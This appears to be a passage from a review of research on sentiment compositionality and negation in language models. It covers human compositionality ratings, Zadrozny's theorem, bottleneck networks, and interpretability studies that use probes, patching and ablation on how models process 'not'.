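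On average, phrases are least compositional when their halves have opposite polarity and most compositional when both halves are positive or both are negative. Figurative phrases also have higher non-compositionality ratings. In other cases, the sentiment depends on common knowledge or on a link between the halves. For example, "Fans of the animated wildlife adventure show will be in warthog heaven" is more positive than its controls, and Dankers and Lucas point out that "warthog heaven" would not have the same effect with fans of a fashion show.

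The dataset provides little evidence about negators. Of the 60 high-rated phrases that Dankers and Lucas print, only "the issue of faith is not explored very deeply" contains "not", and a swap there replaces the whole half of the phrase that contains it. A version of the test for short phrases would have to keep the modifier and swap the argument. Swapping the modifier for another of equal sentiment doesn't work, because "not" and "very" are both neutral adverbs. "Very good" could become "not good", and the test would wrongly count an ordinary phrase as non-compositional.

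### Comparing models with people

Dankers and Lucas fine-tuned eight models on a seven-class version of SST that excluded the tested phrases. They then used each model's predictions to compute its ratings in the same way as people's. The table shows five of the models. The correlation is between the model's signed ratings and people's.

| Model | F1 on SST | Correlation | F1, all 259 phrases | F1, top 67 |
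|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa-base, first fine-tuned on film reviews | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERTweet (pretrained on tweets) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| BERTweet, first fine-tuned on tweet sentiment | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

BERTweet scores only 0.01 below RoBERTa-large on SST, but its correlation is about half as high. With 259 phrases, this difference in correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between the two plain RoBERTa models could easily be. Dankers and Lucas suggest that training on text from another domain makes a model less sensitive to fine differences in film reviews. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the models also differ in other ways.

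All eight models have a lower F1 on the 67 phrases with the highest ratings. RoBERTa-large's F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.37. Part of the drop comes from the selection, because the same human scores determine both which phrases are selected and which answers count as correct. An unusual set of three ratings can put a phrase on the list and also make a sensible prediction count as wrong.

### Too little composition, or too much

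A model that applied one fixed rule to the sentiment of the parts would also fail on these phrases, because it would give a phrase and its controls almost the same score. It would put the oatmeal phrase near 5, while people put it at 2. An error can therefore mean either that a model combines the parts too little, as when it has memorized "not good" but misjudges "not nice", or that it follows a general rule where people make an exception.

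Comparing a model's score with people's scores for the phrase and its controls helps to tell these apart.

| Phrase | People | People, average of controls | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the excitement of eating oatmeal | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| a nearly terminal case of the cutes | 5.33 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| a pressure cooker of horrified awe | 1.00 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| the issue of faith is not explored very deeply | 1.00 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

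RoBERTa-large gets the oatmeal phrase nearly right, so it doesn't just apply one rule to the sentiment of the halves. In the other three rows, its score is closer to the controls' scores than to people's score for the phrase, as would happen if the model relied too much on composition. In 52 of the 60 printed phrases, the model's score differs from people's in the direction of the controls. Even an accurate model would show some of this pattern, because chance errors in the human scores helped put these phrases on the list. Too little composition would show up mainly in phrases not on the list, where people's scores barely change after a swap but a model's might.

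No simple rule is likely to avoid both kinds of error. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* found that neither the last word of a phrase nor its most strongly polar word predicts the phrase's sentiment well.

Language models also rely too much on composition outside sentiment classification. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether models label a trenchcoat, but not a turncoat, as a coat. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 96% across twelve small open models, and in all four model families the larger version did worse than the smaller one it was compared with. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), the idioms that models interpreted correctly had higher compositionality scores than those they got wrong, which suggests that models rely partly on the individual words even in idioms.

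### Can any mapping be compositional?

A well-known objection holds that the whole question is empty, because any assignment of meanings counts as compositional if the combining function can be anything at all. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves a theorem to this effect. For any meaning function $m$, he constructs a new function $\mu$ for which

$$\mu(s \cdot t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu(s)(s) = m(s)$$

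Here $s \cdot t$ is the phrase made from $s$ and $t$. The new meaning of $s$ is a table that lists its old meaning and the result of combining it with every possible partner. In Zadrozny's example, the table for "high" has separate entries for "wall" and "seas", so even the idiom "high seas" becomes compositional. For sentiment, the table for "never" would have separate entries for "good", "easy" and "better".

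Zadrozny proposes restricting which functions are allowed, and illustrates this with decimal numbers. If we split 352 into 35 and 2, its value is 10 × 35 + 2, and the same formula works for every number split that way. If we split it into 3 and 52, its value is 100 × 3 + 52, and the multiplier changes with the length of the second part. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values works for all numbers split this second way. If only polynomials are allowed, then, a system can fail to be compositional. The reversing and shifting rules are similarly restricted, so human ratings could provide evidence against them.

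Westerståhl objects that the theorem avoids the issue because its construction gives every expression a different meaning, so the swap condition can't fail. Pairing each expression with its original meaning, as in $m'(a) = \langle a, m(a) \rangle$, would trivially do the same. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that two expressions can seem alike in meaning without being interchangeable in every phrase. If they aren't interchangeable, a compositional function has to give them different meanings. They argue that requiring expressions that seem alike to have identical meanings adds a condition that isn't in the usual definition.

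Dankers and Lucas agree that a rich enough representation makes every sentiment computation compositional, and that one can dispute whether the oatmeal phrase is an exception. But they deliberately based their ratings on a narrow reading of compositionality, in which each part contributes only its sentiment.

I think this is the right reply for human ratings, but it limits what a swap can show about a neural network.

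A network has different vectors for "good" and "easy", even if it rates the two words equally. It can compute different scores for "never good" and "never easy" from those vectors, so a changed score doesn't prove that it memorized the phrases. A memorizing model in effect stores Zadrozny's table, which has one entry per phrase, so combinations that never occurred in training are again the better test.

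### Limiting what a network can pass on

A researcher can also build the restriction into the network. In *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, Verna Dankers and Ivan Titov did this with Tree-LSTMs, recursive networks that follow the parse tree and use LSTM-style gates. An ordinary Tree-LSTM has enough capacity to pass word identities up the tree and interpret them later. A bottleneck reduces how much information each node can pass on, for example by cutting its vector from 150 numbers to 25.

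The first test used sums such as 10 - (5 + 3), where a node only has to pass on the value of its part. In 12% of the training examples, an exception applied, and a zero in the right half of the sum took the value of the first number in the whole expression. The ordinary network nearly learned these exceptions, which required carrying that first number through the tree. A network can therefore follow a parse tree without computing each phrase from the values of its parts alone. The bottleneck hurt performance on the exceptions far more than on the regular sums.

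For sentiment, Dankers and Titov trained networks on SST-5 with and without a bottleneck and ranked sentences by how much their vectors differed between the two networks. They also trained a small network that received only the sentiment of each word. Up to a point, tighter bottlenecks made the main network's predictions more like the small network's, which supports the idea that a bottleneck forces the model to work from sentiment alone.

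Sentences whose overall sentiment reverses that of their parts scored as less compositional than average, as did the negated sentences from Barnes and colleagues' collection. These scores don't show that negation is irregular. A network that receives only the sentiment of each part gets the same input for "not" and "very" when both are neutral, so even a perfectly regular negator looks like an exception.

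Dankers and Titov then used the ranking to make new test sets. An LSTM classified 50.5% of the most compositional sentences correctly and 39.4% of the least compositional ones. RoBERTa scored 54.6% and 51.6%, but it scored 56.5% on a random split, so the most compositional sentences weren't especially easy for it. The training data also changed with each split, which makes the scores harder to compare.

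They also ran a swap test on the networks themselves, replacing one word at a time with another of the same part of speech and sentiment label, 50 times per sentence. The average change in prediction had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the bottleneck rankings, so the two methods evidently measure partly different things. One reason may be that the swap procedure does not rule out replacing an adverb like "very" with "not".

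### Recent tests on sentiment

Tests from 2025 examine composition at the level of whole texts or in programs designed to be compositional. Kościałkowski and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Divide (Text) and Conquer (Sentiment)*, split texts into sentences or into the aspects they discuss, such as the sound of a pair of headphones. They had a classifier label each piece as negative, neutral or positive, then combined the results. Averaging the results rarely beat applying the same classifier to the whole text. A small network trained to combine them raised accuracy on some datasets, from 68% to 71% on SST and from 73% to 78% on tweets.

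The gain on SST can't come mainly from combining sentences, because only about 2% of the texts contain more than one, so correcting all of those would have raised accuracy by at most two points. The small network trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while the original classifiers did not, so it may have just adjusted their predictions to the new data. Kościałkowski and Marcinkowski also tried splitting sentences into clauses, but gave up partly because the splitting program sometimes dropped "not".

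*Evaluating Compositional Approaches for Focus and Sentiment Analysis* (Kellert, 2025) uses datasets better suited to testing composition than the long reviews used in earlier work. It evaluates methods that combine sentiment by explicit rules, so it is evidence about how well such rules work, not about whether a trained network follows them.

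## What happens inside a model that reads "not"

Swap tests compare a model's outputs, but a network can reach the same output in several ways. Researchers can narrow these down by examining the network's intermediate vectors. Most of this work on "not" concerns factual questions and logical inference, and little of it concerns sentiment.

### Reading activations and changing them

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads add information from other tokens (words or pieces of words) to a token's vector, and a small network called an MLP then processes the vector by itself and adds its own output. The final vector $h$ is therefore a sum:

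$$h = e + \sum_i (a_i + m_i)$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial vector, $a_i$ is what the attention heads in layer $i$ add, and $m_i$ is what the MLP adds. A language model predicts the next word from the final vector of the last token. Researchers call all these internal values activations.

Researchers can study activations by reading information from them with a probe or the logit lens. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, for instance to tell from the vector for "good" whether "not" came before it. The logit lens, which needs no training, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one and lists the words that vector would make more or less likely.

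These methods show that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, eight emotion scores computed from one layer of Qwen2.5-3B predicted SST-2 labels with 79% accuracy. Yet deleting the part of the vectors that holds those scores lowered the model's own accuracy only from 91.0% to 86.8%. Either the model depends little on this information, or it can get it elsewhere.

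To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and observe the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching runs the model on two prompts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the prediction changes to match, the copied activation carried something that affects the prediction. A more precise version copies only the part of a vector that lies along one direction $d$ (a vector of length one):

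$$o' = o - (o \cdot d)\,d + (n \cdot d)\,d$$

Here $o$ is the original activation and $n$ is the activation from the other prompt. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also includes similar random changes for comparison.

### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small language models. They put positive and negative adjectives into a template about a film and looked for a direction that separated the vectors for the positive adjectives from those for the negative ones. They used five methods, one of which subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one, and all five gave similar directions.

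The sentiment direction also affects predictions on real reviews. The researchers took SST sentences that a Pythia model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, then removed the direction from every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, which is 76% of the way to guessing, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model evidently collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation after it, so a probe of only the vector for "bad" may miss part of how the model represents "isn't bad".

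To study negation, Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples, such as "Don't doubt it", and measured where the negated word lay along the sentiment direction in GPT-2's first and tenth layers. Between 78% and 100% of the words switched between positive and negative, depending on how the researchers had found the direction. "Doubt", for example, started negative and became positive within a few layers. The median flip size ranged from 44% to 107%, which is apparently the word's new distance from the average as a percentage of its old distance. A partial reversal would fit human ratings better than a full one, but these percentages are a poor measure of strength because vectors from different layers don't share a common scale.

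Tigges and colleagues also found individual neurons (single units in the MLPs) that respond to negated phrases. One responds to "hesitate" after a negator, as in "I would not hesitate". Another responds to many negative words after contractions such as "didn't". We might expect a model that memorizes phrases to have neurons like the first, but the second is closer to a general rule. They call these examples anecdotal, and they didn't work out how the model flips a word's sentiment.

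Later work located parts of the process more precisely. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), patching had its largest effect around layers four and five, and a few attention heads accounted for most of it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the heads with the most influence on identifying negators and their scopes were in the middle and late layers of GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B.

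### Suppressing "gas" or representing "not gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* uses 162 questions in four wordings each, which gives 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model has to rate a suitable answer above an unsuitable one, such as "dog" above "frog" for the second prompt.

A model could do this in two ways. Under suppression, it first makes all animals more likely and then makes amphibians less likely. Under construction, it computes a vector for the whole phrase "not an amphibian" that directly makes suitable answers more likely. Construction is closer to compositionality, because the model forms a meaning for the negated phrase.

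The researchers traced how Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B process "not". In the early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of 32, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector for "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". In the middle layers, attention carries information about the negated phrase to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Disabling attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, which shows that the model uses this step.

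To find out what the attention heads carry, the researchers applied the logit lens to layers 10 to 18 and took the ten most promoted words from each layer. These included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 80% of examples, another language model judged that at least one of the promoted words fitted the negated phrase. In more than 30%, it judged that one of the most suppressed words was related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" when the negated phrase was about Europe. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is more prominent.

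The evidence that both mechanisms exist is stronger than the evidence for their relative importance. Each example has up to 90 promoted words, and a single match is enough for it to count. The percentages measure how often signs of each mechanism appear, not how much each contributes to the answer. A strong suppression effect in a third of the examples could matter more than a weak construction effect in most of them.

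The researchers also looked for MLP features that turn the constructed phrase into an answer. They inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts and found interpretable ones for only eight prompts. One such feature promotes "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. These findings agree with construction but cover few cases.

### Why the answers are still often wrong

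The researchers traced much of the six models' low accuracy on negated prompts to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. One resulting error is "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". "Fly" and "bird" often occur together, and this association outweighs the negation.

To test this explanation, they disabled attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each token could draw information only from itself and the marker at the start of the text. The table shows the best result for each model. These figures use one pair of answers per prompt, so the starting accuracies are lower than those given earlier, which average over several answers.

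| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | With negation, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

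Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points without any retraining. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, but that choice alone can't easily explain why all six models improved. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention isn't the only problem.

Across saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then recovered. This pattern fits a model that learns word associations before it learns to override them, and it suggests that the models with accuracy near 50% were not guessing.

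Yoon and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 3-12B, give a partly different account. When the model correctly names a city that is not the capital of Spain, some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, Madrid, while others strengthen the general category of cities. MLP neurons then promote a city such as Paris, and the candidates tend to be the same few whatever the original answer was. This looks more like rejecting one answer and falling back on a default than building a meaning for "not the capital of Spain".

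They also found that when the model repeated its original answer, the mechanism was active but too weak. When the model changed its answer, one important head's attention to the words that identify the original answer dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated itself, the drop was smaller, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the changes in selected neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in 41% of the failed cases.

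The two studies used different models and prompts, so both accounts could be right. Both found that a model can process "not" internally and still give the answer it would have given without the word.

### Comparing two polarities

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied how a model processes negation in natural language inference, a task in which it labels a claim true, false or unknown given some assumptions. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

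Their hypothesis is that a model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, and whether their polarities agree. Let $p_i$ be 1 if assumption $i$ is affirmative and -1 if it is negated, and let $p_c$ be the same for the claim. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the two describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The answer then depends on

$$r = \sum_i m_i \, p_i \, p_c$$

with 1 meaning true, -1 false and 0 unknown. The formula assumes that at most one assumption matches the claim.

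Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini largely behave this way. When prompts contained three assumptions, one of which matched the claim, Qwen3-8B answered 98.9% correctly and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Negating the matching assumption changed Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as negating one of the others, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much. Negators in sentences irrelevant to the claim therefore had little effect on either model, just as irrelevant negation should have little effect on a sentiment classifier.

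To test the mechanism, Doan and colleagues searched the activations for a small set of directions corresponding to each quantity in the formula. They then copied the values along those directions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. When they copied the values for polarity agreement (the product $p_i p_c$) between prompts with the same matching status, the prediction held more than 99% of the time. When they copied the values for event matching at the end of the claim, it held in 88% to 91% of cases.

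The strictest test started with prompts whose correct answer was "unknown". The researchers copied in an event match from one prompt and a polarity relation from another to try to change the answer to "true" or "false".

| Model | Target answer | Best result from copying one quantity | Copying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | false | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | true | 12.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | false | 0.7% | 92.3% |
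| Qwen3-8B | true | 2.8% | 98.5% |

Neither quantity was enough alone, so the model must combine them. But the result doesn't show that it literally multiplies them, or that it represents polarity agreement the same way in every context. Doan and colleagues copied an "agree" or "disagree" value from a prompt without a matching event into a prompt that had a match and the same value. If the model represented agreement the same way in both prompts, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5% of cases.

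The directions for polarity agreement, found using only "did not", also worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and even "failed to". The model therefore represents something more general than the word "not".

The formula treats negation as a change of sign, as the reversing rule does for sentiment. This works for John's visit, which either happened or didn't. But a model could track polarity agreement perfectly and still be unable to place "not terrible" between "good" and "bad".

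### Degree adverbs

No published study appears to examine what happens inside a language model when "extremely" or "fairly" modifies a sentiment word. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* measures only outputs. Tigges and colleagues tested adverbs in sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination", where the adverb expresses a mood rather than changing the strength of another word.

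The closest work is on adjectives that differ in strength. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) feeds a model lists such as "good great wonderful awesome" in ten orders, averages the vectors for each word, and tries to use the averages to rank the words by strength. The same method could rank "fairly good", "good" and "extremely good".

The sentiment direction may not represent strength well enough to measure an adverb's effect. When Tigges and colleagues sorted words by their position along it, they found clearly positive and negative words at the two ends and neutral words across a wide middle region, with no gradual change from strong to weak sentiment. An experiment would need to check that the direction places "great" beyond "good" before using it to test "very good". It could then compare the shifts that adverbs cause with human ratings. *Does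 Slightly Mean Somewhat?* cites a 1959 study by Norman Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" acted as stable multipliers of an adjective's strength. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that an adverb's effect can vary from word to word.

### A correct representation and a wrong label

Apart from the work on the sentiment direction, these studies of negation used questions or inference tasks, so the idea that sentiment classifiers work the same way is a conjecture. If they do, a model could represent "isn't bad" correctly and still label it negative. Early attention would move information about "isn't" to "bad", and the middle layers would compute a vector for something neutral or mildly positive. Later attention could then return to "bad" and add support for the label "negative".

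Other research shows that the sentiment labels a model gives can be less accurate than the information in its activations would allow. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict sentiment from the activations of Llama models. On SST-2, the best probe for the one-billion-parameter model was 94.5% accurate, compared with 72.1% for the model itself when prompted without examples. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.1% and 93.4%. The probes learned from 6,920 labelled sentences, so part of the gap reflects their training rather than information that the models already used.

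*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* has a simpler example. The researchers fitted a classifier to one number, the difference between the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5-3B gave to "positive" and "negative". Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 81.0% to 91.3%. Such a classifier can do little more than move the cut-off between positive and negative, so the model had mostly ranked the sentences well but put the cut-off in the wrong place. A misplaced cut-off would cause the most errors on phrases near neutral, such as "isn't bad". The same adjustment did not help the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Neither study reports results for negated sentences separately.

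If the conjecture is right, a failed paired test doesn't show that a model cannot compose "isn't" with "bad". A better cut-off or a change to the late layers might fix the failure without new examples of negation. Tao and Kamata's extra training on negated reviews could have worked by teaching BERT either what "not" does to a phrase or how to use what it already represented.

The findings may not carry over to a model fine-tuned on SST. Such a model learns to produce sentiment labels directly, and this training may weaken shortcuts that help predict ordinary text. The number of labels could also matter, because a binary model that rules out "negative" has only "positive" left, while a five-class model still has to choose among four labels. The default answers that Yoon and colleagues found could lead it to the wrong one.

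One test would be to train a linear probe to predict human sentiment scores from the model's activations on phrases without negators, then apply it to "isn't bad" and similar phrases. If the training data included negated phrases, the probe itself could learn the effect of "isn't". If the probe's scores matched human ratings on phrases that the model labelled wrongly, researchers could disable late attention and see whether the labels improved.
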